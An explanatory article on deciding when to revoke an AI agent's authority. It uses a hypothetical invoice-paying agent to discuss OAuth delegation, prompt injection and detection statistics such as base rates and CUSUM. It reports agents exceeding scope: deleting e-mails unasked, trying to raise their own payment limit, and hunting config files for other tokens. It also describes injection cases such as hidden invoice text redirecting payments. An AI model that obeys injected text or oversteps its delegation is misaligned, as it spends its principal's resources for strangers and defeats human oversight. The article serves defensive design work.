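# When to revoke an AI agent's authority: detecting prompt injection, exceeded scope and compromised sessions

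## How an AI agent receives authority and loses it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. It has no rights of its own and can use these tools only because its principal, the person or organisation it works for, has delegated part of their authority to it. Revocation is the withdrawal of that delegation before it expires, so that the principal can stop an agent that seems to have gone wrong. This can be hard to recognise, because an agent can spend its principal's money for somebody else's benefit while every credential involved remains valid.

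An imaginary company uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent reads e-mail from suppliers, looks up purchase orders, and pays bills of up to $1,000 without approval. It can also send e-mail to addresses inside the company. When an invoice arrives as a scan or in an odd file format, the agent hands the conversion to a second agent. One Monday, a stationery supplier sends a scanned invoice for $640.

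### One invoice, from instruction to payment

The accounts manager, speaking for the company, types an instruction to pay the supplier invoices that match an order. The company is the principal. Its instruction is a goal in ordinary English, so no program can check a bank transfer against it directly. That check needs a structured record of the operations, objects and recipients that the task permits, the time window, and how far the agent may pass its authority on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this record an "authorization envelope". A delegation's scope is the set of actions, resources and limits it permits. The invoice agent's scope covers one mailbox, the order database, payments up to $1,000, internal mail and the hand-over of documents for conversion.

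The authorising system turns that scope into a credential that a bank or a mail server will accept. It issues, checks and withdraws delegations, and it runs outside the agent's model. Such systems usually start from OAuth 2.0, an internet standard that predates language-model agents by a decade. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains the practice that OAuth replaced. Someone who wanted a printing service to fetch her photos from a website gave the service her password. The service could then do anything she could, and she could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other service as well. Under OAuth, she instead logs in to an authorization server, which issues the printing service an access token, a credential with a particular scope and lifetime.

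The invoice agent's runtime (the conventional program around the model, which holds its credentials) requests authorisation. The manager approves the request at the authorization server, and the runtime receives a grant. The runtime proves its own identity to the server, presents the grant and receives an access token. It then attaches the token to each request it sends to the payment service, which validates the token and carries out the request.

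An access token can hold only part of what the company intends. Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels, such as "may send e-mail", with no room for a recipient or a reason. A later extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured field for finer detail. A draft published by the IETF (2022), the body that publishes these standards, gives the example of a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". That works well for a single payment that somebody has already decided on, but on Monday nobody can list the suppliers who will send the invoice agent bills by Friday. So the company authorizes a whole class of payments with a ceiling, and any payment in that class looks acceptable to the bank, including payments the company would never have wanted.

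Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, even if circumstances change. They would treat delegation more like a contract, with conditions that the authorising system checks again at each request. For example, the delegation might be valid only for ten seconds or only on secure hardware.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works once it has its token. The model receives its context, meaning all the text it has so far, and proposes an action. The runtime carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model proposes the next one. Each proposal is a tool call, which names an operation and its parameters, such as "pay" with an amount, an account number and an order number. The sequence of calls depends on what the model reads along the way, so it isn't fixed in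 advance.

All of this happens within a session, a continuing exchange in which services rely on the earlier log-in and context without checking them again. Sessions avoid a lot of repeated checking, but as Muruaga points out, they also mean that the agent's permissions stay as they were at the start and that services typically judge each request without considering the agent's earlier actions.

The stationer's invoice is a scan, so the invoice agent passes it to the converter. This is a delegation too, from one agent to another. The converter needs to read one file and return text. If the invoice agent simply handed over its own token, the converter could pay bills. Muruaga gives a rule that prevents this. A scope S has four parts: the resources R, the types of action A, the classes of data D, and a list X of combinations of actions that the principal forbids. When authority passes down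 the chain, the authorising system combines the scope of the agent handing it over with the scope that the recipient's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The converter gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. Authority can therefore shrink at a hand-over but never grow. The standards in use don't compute this intersection. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a server swaps one token for another when one party acts for a second. The new token can record who is acting for whom, but that record doesn't limit the authority passed along. McGuinness (2026), in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says the existing specifications have no consistent way to write this record across the different kinds of token.

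With the converted text in its context, the agent looks up the order, finds that $640 matches, and proposes the payment. The model can only propose. To reach the bank, the proposal must pass an enforcement point, where software allows or refuses a tool call before it takes effect. This one checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it covers payments, and that the amount does not exceed $1,000. An invoice for $1,400 would wait for a human signature. The $640 payment goes through, and the agent emails the manager to confirm it.

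An instruction to the model, such as "always ask before paying more than $1,000", can't replace that check, because the model may disregard it. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the check, from a guard right beside the model to the service at the far end, and find the same trade-off throughout. A guard near the model has plenty of information about the task but less power to enforce anything, since a call that takes another route avoids it. The bank, at the far end, can refuse any payment, but often has only the identity of whoever presented the token to go on.

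The delegation ends when the token expires or when someone revokes it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure, mostly for routine cases in which a user logs out or uninstalls an application and the application tells the authorization server that it no longer needs its token. The server invalidates that token and, depending on its policy, related tokens and the grant behind them. The person who gave the grant can also withdraw it, and the server may invalidate tokens without a request "in order to mitigate security threats". The standard lets the server's operator decide what counts as a threat and how much certainty is needed to act on one.

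The company could revoke only part of the agent's authority, stopping payments while the agent goes on reading mail, or suspend the authority until somebody has reviewed the case. Getting the revocation to the bank before the agent's next payment arrives is a separate problem.

### Why the model may obey the invoice

The scan could also contain an instruction, in type too pale for a person to notice, for any automated assistant to first pay an overdue balance of $940 to a given account number. The converter would turn this into text like the rest of the page, and it would enter the invoice agent's context next to the manager's instruction. The model may well propose the payment. Prompt injection is text like this, written by someone with no authority to instruct the agent and placed in material the agent reads so that it will follow the text as an instruction.

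Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers prevent SQL injection by sending the developer's command separately from the form's contents, so the database engine never interprets the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one, not an access token) from all the text so far, and it enforces no boundary between what the developer wrote and what a stranger wrote. David C's example is a CV with a hidden line telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

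Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same conversion for every source. The word "pay" gets the same numbers whether the manager or the forger typed it. Later layers of the model then blend information from all positions in the text to produce the next output, so the forger's words feed into the same computation that decides which tool to call. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of these internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

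P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If TV were 0.9, even the ideal observer would be wrong 5% of the time.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The raw embeddings of instructions and data obviously overlap, since the two share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap continues in the deeper layers, where position and context have altered the numbers. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection, but this does not establish how often a particular model fails. They also exempt designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, and designs in which an external policy engine decides on tool calls. The company's enforcement point is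 in the second group, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Researchers can measure how often models fail to separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into a model's architecture, describes a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part, and a model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported that none of nine leading models of its day had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart, and that neither better prompts nor further training produced reliable separation without making the models less useful. Those models are now old. According to Surapani and colleagues, models trained to rank instructions by source propose fewer unauthorised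 actions, but the final decision on each call should still be made outside the model. That seems right for an agent that can pay strangers, because a lower failure rate helps, but an attacker can keep trying with as many invoices as he likes.

### The confused deputy

At the enforcement point, the $940 payment passes the same checks as the stationer's $640 did. The token is genuine and unexpired, it covers payments, and the amount is under $1,000, so the payment goes through.

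The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had given the compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

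Hardy blames the fact that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the company that had installed it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Nobody had stolen a password, and the compiler's code was correct when it was written. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler a capability for that file, and a user with no right to the billing file doesn't have one for it.

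The invoice agent is a deputy of the same kind. The forger has no authority over the company's money, but he can put text in front of an agent that does. Surapani and colleagues describe nearly the same attack in their review, where an instruction to summarise invoices leads, through a poisoned message and a finance sub-agent, to a payment service that authenticates the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the call. They also note three changes since Tymshare: the program making the choice is now probabilistic, several agents and services share the authority, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command.

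Capabilities would probably help partly here. Each purchase order could come with a reference that can only be used to pay that supplier's known account, which would make the forger's account number useless to the agent. But somebody has to create those references before the invoices arrive, and Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applied this discipline from end to end. David C is more pessimistic, calling language models "inherently confusable" deputies and saying that one can reduce the risk and the damage but not remove the fault. The two views are compatible, because a capability limits what a confused model can spend without making it less confused.

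The term has a second use in this literature. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it to a case where an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database asks an agent that is. The person using the agent's authority there is its legitimate user, while in the invoice case it is an outsider whose text the agent read. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for the outsider's case and lists token theft, where the thief presents the stolen token from somewhere else, as a different threat.

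A valid token is evidence that the company granted this authority and that whoever presents the token holds it, but it doesn't show whose purpose a particular payment serves. Muruaga separates whether the agent may take an action from whether that action is relevant to its task, two questions that a single check tends to conflate. The bank can answer the first from the token but needs other evidence for the second. Injected instructions, an agent's own overreach and a stolen session can all lead to a payment request that looks much like an honest one. If the authorising system revokes authority on a weak suspicion, honest suppliers go unpaid and the manager learns to switch the safeguard off. If it waits for proof, the money may already be gone. What would the system have to observe before it withdrew this agent's authority?

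## Manipulated agent, exceeded scope, compromised session: three different failures

When to revoke an agent's authority depends on which of three failures has occurred. An agent is manipulated when injected instructions change its actions. It exceeds its scope when it does, or tries to do, something its delegation doesn't permit, whether or not someone caused it to. A session is compromised when an outsider controls the agent's credentials, its connection, or the channel through which it receives instructions.

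Each of these failures can happen alone. A supplier could manipulate an invoice agent by hiding an instruction in an invoice to pay it first. If the agent obeys, the bill is still genuine, the payment is in scope and nobody has stolen anything. An agent that gives itself access to a second mailbox to speed up its work has exceeded its scope without an attacker. Someone who copies the agent's token and uses it to pay himself from another computer has compromised the session, though the agent did nothing wrong. One failure can also lead to another, for instance when injected text makes the agent mail its token to a stranger.

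Other lists make similar distinctions. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST sets aside weaknesses in authentication, which agents share with other software, and separates attacks through hostile data, such as prompt injection, from harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. It adds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That seems right for a single tool call, since the bank can refuse a payment without knowing what prompted it. But revocation also affects calls the agent hasn't made yet, and the cause determines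 whether a new token or an empty context would make those calls safe.

### From reading an instruction to acting on it

Manipulation has four stages. The injected text is present when the forger's scan arrives in the mailbox. The agent reads it when the text enters the model's context. The plan changes when the model starts working towards a payment it would not otherwise have considered. The agent acts when it makes a tool call it would not have made without the text, or omits one it would have made. The agent counts as manipulated only once it acts, and a call that the enforcement point refuses still counts. The test is whether the call was more likely than in the same session without the injected text. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

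Most prompt injection attempts fail. Muruaga cites two benchmarks. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models had success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. In TRAP, the rates were 13–43% across six models. A system that revoked authority whenever hostile text appeared would therefore mostly revoke it from agents that had ignored the text.

An agent can do a lot of work between reading injected content and taking the harmful action. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes staged attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in which the injected content passed through files, memory and work handed to sub-agents before any consequential action. The agents still completed the user's task. Proof that a run was attacked therefore doesn't identify the first call at which there was enough evidence to step in.

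The change of plan is the hardest stage to observe from outside the model. *AgentTracer* (2026), a method for tracing injections back to their source, works best on agents that record their reasoning before each call. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, similarly divides an agent's work into forming beliefs, forming intentions and obtaining permission. It traces many different attacks to permissions that stay fixed while the trustworthiness of the agent's beliefs and intentions changes.

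### What the company wrote and what it wanted

Software can check the invoice agent's actions against its written scope, but the company's purpose is narrower than that scope. The company wants to pay the supplier once for the goods it ordered. Suppose the stationer sends a reminder and the agent pays the $640 again. The reminder matches an order and the amount is under the limit, so the second payment breaks no written rule, and there has been no attack.

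An agent can exceed its delegation in two ways. A scope violation breaks the written permissions, so software can confirm it by checking the agent's call against them. A departure from purpose is an action that the permissions allow but the principal did not want, and identifying one takes some interpretation. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between what the permissions allow and what the principal wants to OAuth's broad permissions.

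*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which e-mails she could delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The deleted e-mails are promotions, so she loses nothing, but she never authorized the agent to delete them. Each of the 286 test tasks has a contract consisting of the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that fall outside its scope. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions possible, because being able to delete files does not mean an agent has permission to do so.

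Agents running on four recent models took at least one such action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they went out of bounds more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injections (17.6%). The comparison is weak evidence that injection is the lesser danger, because it covers only the injections built into the benchmark, but it is much better evidence that agents often overreach with no attacker present.

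Sometimes nobody can say whether an action fitted the purpose. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) treats the principal's mandate as a record pieced together from instructions, tickets and policies. The evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, and the paper proposes sending unknown cases for review without calling them violations. It describes two coding agents that issued DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a whole database table, on live company systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had just created them and meant to rebuild them. This anonymised anecdote comes from a security company, but it shows how an authorised action can look disastrous.

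### The authorization-execution gap

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the authorization-execution gap as the divergence between what a principal intends to authorize and what the agent executes. The principal puts her intention into words (delegation). The agent works out a task and a scope from those words (interpretation), then plans and calls tools (execution). It may pass partial results to another agent, which has to interpret them again (handoff). The run ends with a set of actions that someone can compare with the original intention (termination).

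Their example is Alice, who asks an agent to book an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. The gap can open in three places:

- **Incomplete delegation.** Alice didn't say whether $250 means the listed fare or the final charge, or what to do if no such flight exists.
- **A corrupted channel.** A banner on the booking site recommends business class for $40 more, and the agent treats it as if it were Alice's own preference.
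- **Fragmented composition.** One agent keeps to the morning, a second finds an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without knowing about the budget. Alice pays $263, although each step looked acceptable by itself.

Wu and colleagues argue that the same visible failure can come from any of these three sources, and that a defence aimed at the symptom can miss the cause. In their position paper, they support this claim by sorting published attacks and failures into the three sources, and they report no experiment. They concede that no system can observe the intended scope directly, and ask only for enough evidence during the run to decide whether the agent should proceed, pause or refer the matter to someone.

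Wu and colleagues classify failures by where the divergence entered, but the decision to revoke depends on what can no longer be trusted, and the two classifications don't correspond one to one. Channel corruption is close to manipulation, but exceeded scope is split between incomplete delegation and fragmentation. In the case of the $263 flight, scope was exceeded although no single agent misbehaved. Revoking any one agent's authority would do little for Alice, because the fault was that the budget wasn't passed on with the task. An agent that understands an explicit limit and tries to get round it anyway doesn't fit any of their three sources of divergence well. A thief with a valid token falls largely outside their account, because they assume an honest principal and trustworthy authorisation infrastructure.

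### Six hard cases

A supplier's invoice for $900 matches an order for $900, but it contains hidden text instructing automated readers to replace the account number on file with another one. The agent pays the new account. Its permissions allow the payment, so it has not exceeded its scope, but it has been manipulated into departing from its purpose. The problem is the injected text in the session's context. The company still wants an agent with these permissions, and the token is in the right hands, so the company would withdraw only this session's power to pay. A new session that had never read the invoice could use the same grant.

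The case is different if the false number is printed on the invoice and the company's procedure is to pay whatever account is printed there. The agent has then followed the company's instructions using false data, as a clerk might. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes trust in the authority to act from trust in the information acted upon. The false invoice is ordinary fraud, and the company should change its procedure.

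**An agent that raises its own limit.** A $1,400 invoice is waiting for a signature while the manager is away, and the supplier mentions a late fee. The agent finds that it can reach the payment system's settings and tries to raise its limit to $1,500. This resembles an incident in Anthropic's internal log, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Here the context and the instruction are both genuine, so clearing the context wouldn't help; the same agent would face the same invoice. The company can no longer rely on the authority it granted, because it assumed the agent would work within its limit. The obvious response is to withdraw the agent's access to the settings.

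If the agent had only asked the manager for a higher limit, it would not have violated anything. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before completing a task went out of bounds in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and the tasks on which agents consult the user may differ from those on which they don't.

In a compromised session, a thief might use a copy of an agent's token while the agent keeps paying the right bills. The agent's context, plans and record of calls are all in order, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal the theft. Only the credential has failed, and the authorising system could revoke it and issue the agent a new one. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) defines the power to cause an action separately from permission and from possession of a credential, and notes that having this power does not make its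 use legitimate. The thief has this power by himself if the bank pays whoever presents the token, but not if the bank also requires confirmation from a system he doesn't control.

Suppose instead that the thief has the manager's login. He types instructions, and the agent carries them out as it was designed to. Replacing the agent's token wouldn't stop him, because he could keep sending instructions through the login. The company would have to revoke the login and cancel any tasks that came through it.

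On Wednesday the real manager tells the agent to stop paying invoices and list them for an auditor. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly after it reads new text, much as it would after an injection, but nothing has failed. The old grant is out of date, and the agent's payment permissions should be withdrawn only because the new task doesn't need them. The danger is an action already under way. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* compares this to a familiar software flaw, in which a program checks a condition and the condition changes before the program relies on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies the same problem in agents that make lasting changes based on an approval that was valid earlier in the run. A payment that the agent prepared on Tuesday and sends on Thursday would exceed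 what the manager now wants, even though she had approved it.

**Injected instructions saved in memory.** Some agents keep notes between sessions. The invoice agent saves a summary of a supplier's letter, including a planted line about where to send future payments, and acts on it the following Monday. If the agent saves a summary of every letter, the manipulation begins only when the note alters a payment. If the planted text made it write the note, the manipulation began in the first session. Wu and colleagues call this authority promotion, because the agent later treats a stranger's text as its principal's word. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a history of such attacks, describes how injections developed from single tricks into implants that persist across sessions, and the experiments in *AgentTracer* reproduced 45 cross-session attacks. Neither a new token nor a new session helps,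 since the agent will read the note again. The problem is in the memory, so the company would have to remove the entry or take away the agent's access to it. Muruaga's threat model excludes this case because it assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions.

Hidden text in a scan manipulates the converter, which returns an invoice with a false account number. The invoice agent pays it without ever reading the injected instruction. The converter's narrow scope doesn't prevent this, because the attack only requires it to return text. The bank's records may trace the payment only to the invoice agent, which was not manipulated. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing policy engines tend to reduce a chain of delegations to its most recent caller. The right response is to revoke the converter's authority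 and withdraw any pending payments that rely on its output. If the converter instead passes on the hidden instruction and the invoice agent obeys it, both agents have been manipulated and both contexts are suspect.

| Case | Failure | No longer trustworthy | What there would be to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 goes to an injected account | Manipulation and departure from purpose | Context | This session's power to pay |
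| Agent tries to raise its own limit | Scope violation | Grant | Access to the settings, perhaps more |
| Thief uses the agent's token | Session compromise | Credential | The token |
| Thief uses the manager's login | Session compromise | Instructing channel | The login and tasks given through it |
| Manager changes the task | None | Old grant, now out of date | Permissions the new task doesn't need |
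| Stored text acts a week later | Manipulation | Memory | The entry, or access to the memory |
| Converter returns a false account number | Manipulation of the converter only | Converter's context and output | The converter's delegation and payments based on its output |

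## How strong a signal must be to justify revocation

An authorising system has to infer these failures from signals, such as an odd instruction in an invoice or a token arriving from an unfamiliar network address. Each of these signals also appears sometimes when nothing is wrong. Whether to revoke depends on how probable the failure is given the signal, and on how much harm would come from revoking unnecessarily or from leaving authority in place after a real failure.

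### Why most alarms are false

Consider a hypothetical company whose agents run 10,000 sessions, 10 of which outsiders compromise. Its detector raises an alarm in 90% of the compromised sessions and 1% of the healthy ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy sessions | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

About 9 of the roughly 109 alarms are real, or about 8%. A company that revoked authority on every alarm would interrupt about eleven healthy sessions for each compromised one it stopped.

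Expecting something nearer 90% is the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even with a detector that caught every intrusion, the site would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a human operator who saw that many false alarms to start ignoring all alarms. Automatic revocation avoids that problem, but every false alarm still stops somebody's work.

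The same thing happens with prompt injection. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that 89% of their best-scoring detector's alarms would be right if one input in ten were an attack, and 7% if one in a thousand were. They call the one-in-a-thousand rate realistic, but they assumed it rather than measured it.

### Likelihood ratios and second signals

The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a session is compromised are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of the alarm is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90, since the alarm appears 90 times more often in compromised sessions than in healthy ones. Bayes' rule then says

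odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

which gives 90 to 999, or 8% again. The likelihood ratio describes the detector and the prior odds describe the company's situation. Shire and Kim's 89% and 7% look like a detector falling apart, but both correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75. Only the base rate changed.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which healthy sessions the tester uses to measure false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects a mistake in its first version, which had used sessions where an attack had taken place but the defence had held. The detector fired in 41.2% of 4,160 ordinary sessions with no attack. Even if it caught every attack, its likelihood ratio would be only about 2.4.

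A second signal that appears in 80% of compromised sessions and 4% of healthy ones has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the two signals are independent, their ratios multiply. When both appear, the odds that the session is compromised become 1,800 to 999, and the probability rises from 8% to about 64%. In the table, the second signal would appear in about 7 of the 9 real alarms and only 4 of the 100 false ones.

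A second signal adds much less evidence if it tends to raise the same false alarms as the first. Suppose both signals come from classifiers that read the same invoice, and an honest supplier has written "please disregard our previous instructions". If that wording leads the first classifier to flag the invoice, it will probably lead the second to flag it too. If the second fires on half of the 100 false alarms instead of 4% of them, about 7 of the 57 sessions flagged by both are real cases, and the probability that such a session is real is 13%. The calculation depends on the second signal's likelihood ratio among sessions in which the first has already fired, which here drops from 20 to 1.6. Two checks by the same language model have a similar problem even when they read different material, because the model may repeat its mistakes. *Many Steps into One* (2026), citing Kim and colleagues,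 notes that the errors of language models are correlated. An odd phrase in an invoice and an unfamiliar network address are more likely to be independent, since an innocent cause of one would rarely produce the other.

Some products add up weighted risk scores instead. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) cites one vendor's documentation, where the software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A request for credentials that one detector rates 85% probable adds only 0.38, so the message gets through if the other two probabilities are low. Zabolotnii proposes that any single failed mandatory check should be enough to block the action. He also proves that for yes-or-no signals, the two approaches always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided each signal sometimes fires alone.

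This is a weaker objection to Bayes' rule than it may seem, because although adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is also a weighted sum, the weights come from measured rates. A check that almost never fails in a healthy session therefore gets enough weight to decide the outcome by itself. But no way of combining signals makes up for a missing detector. Of 79 planted faults written by another company's model, Zabolotnii's mandatory checks and the best-tuned weighted score missed the same 35.

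### How probable is probable enough

Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes. The company needs a threshold somewhere in between. Let p be the probability of a failure given the signals so far. Let L be the loss that revocation would prevent if the failure is real, and C the cost of interrupting the work if it isn't. Leaving the authority in place costs p × L on average, and withdrawing it costs (1 − p) × C. The system should therefore revoke when

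p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose C is $50, for the manager's time and a late payment. If a compromised agent could still send out $5,000, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1%, so an alarm that is right 8% of the time justifies revocation. If the agent could lose the company only $200, the threshold is 50/250, or 20%, and the same alarm doesn't justify it. Over 10,000 sessions, revoking on every alarm costs about $5,000 in interrupted work and prevents $45,000 in losses in the first case, but only $1,800 in the second.

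By the same rule, a signal justifies revocation when its likelihood ratio exceeds C/L divided by the prior odds. With these figures, that threshold is about 10 for the agent that could lose $5,000 and about 250 for the agent that could lose $200. The two independent signals above have a combined ratio of 1,800, which is enough for either agent. The two classifiers reading the same invoice have a combined ratio of only 144, which is too low for the agent that could lose $200.

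The base rate is the least certain number in this calculation. If outsiders compromise 1 session in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the alarm is right 0.9% of the time, just below even the 1% threshold. Axelsson admitted that his own base rates were subjective, and a company with few confirmed incidents can hardly estimate its own any better. But it can repeat the calculation over a range of base rates and see whether the decision changes. For the agent with $200 at stake, a tenfold lower base rate doesn't change the decision, because the alarm was already too weak to justify revocation.

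C and L also depend on what the company withdraws. Stopping payments while letting the agent keep reading mail interrupts less work than revoking all access, which lowers C and therefore the threshold. Each type of failure also needs its own calculation. A token used from an unfamiliar address may have a high likelihood ratio for a stolen credential but a ratio near 1 for a manipulated agent, so it could justify replacing the token but nothing else.

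### How small error rates add up

The figures so far were rates per session, but many detectors judge one action or one document at a time. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.4% of healthy actions. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy session of 100 actions is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

A system that revoked on the first flag would interrupt a third of such sessions.

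*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect with real detectors. The study replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs, with no attack present. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs, and 69.1% of tasks had at least one flagged output. For the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the figures were 0.6% and 2.1%. The tasks averaged only 3.5 outputs each. For tasks of that length, the simple formula, which assumes independent errors, gives about 71% and 2%, close to the measured rates.

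The assumption that errors are independent is less accurate on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of outputs and at least one output in 80.3% of tasks. If errors were independent, it would have flagged at least one output in about 92% of tasks. Some of the gap may come from tasks of unequal length, but errors probably also cluster, because a detector that misreads one format tends to misread it every time.

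One remedy is to require several flags before revoking. If the check with the 0.4% error rate must fire three times, the chance of a false revocation in 100 actions drops from 33% to about 0.8%. This again assumes that errors are independent. If one supplier's harmless template sets off the check every time, three false flags are nearly as likely as one.

Waiting for three flags also lets real failures through. If a manipulated agent makes five harmful calls and the check has a one-half chance of catching each, it raises at least one flag in 97% of such attacks but three or more in only 50%. If the attacker needs only one payment, the rule never triggers. A fixed count also works poorly in long sessions because old flags never expire. In a healthy session of 1,000 actions, the chance of at least three false flags is 76%.

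### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Sequential detection deals with evidence that arrives bit by bit, where a system has to decide after each observation whether to raise an alarm or wait. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each observation:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t))

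Here z(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest observation. An observation more typical of a failure raises S, and one more typical of healthy work lowers it. The system raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long spell of good behaviour doesn't offset evidence of a later attack.

If the check that flags 0.4% of healthy actions flags 40% of a manipulated agent's actions, each flag adds log(0.40/0.004), about 4.6, and each unflagged action subtracts about 0.5. With h set to 5, one flag isn't enough to raise the alarm. A second flag raises it only if it comes within nine actions of the first, because after that the unflagged actions have subtracted too much of what the first flag added.

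Revoking on a single flag would cause a false alarm every 250 healthy actions on average and detect a manipulation after an average of 2.5 actions. Assuming independent errors, CUSUM raises those averages to about 7,300 and 5, so a manipulated agent takes two or three more actions before it is detected. The chance of a false alarm in a healthy session of 1,000 actions is about 13% with CUSUM, compared with 76% for the rule that counts three flags.

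Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) gives the best achievable delay as proportional to

log(γ) / KL

where γ is the average number of observations before a false alarm and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much healthy and failed behaviour differ. Going from one false alarm per thousand observations to one per million therefore only about doubles the delay. If healthy and failed behaviour look nearly alike, KL is close to zero and the delay becomes very long. Two detectors' delays are comparable only at the same γ, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) adjusts its detectors' thresholds to match before comparing them.

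These examples assume independence for convenience, but some sequential tests do not require it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one that limits false alarms but requires a known ceiling on the chance of a bad event in an unattacked run, given everything that came before.

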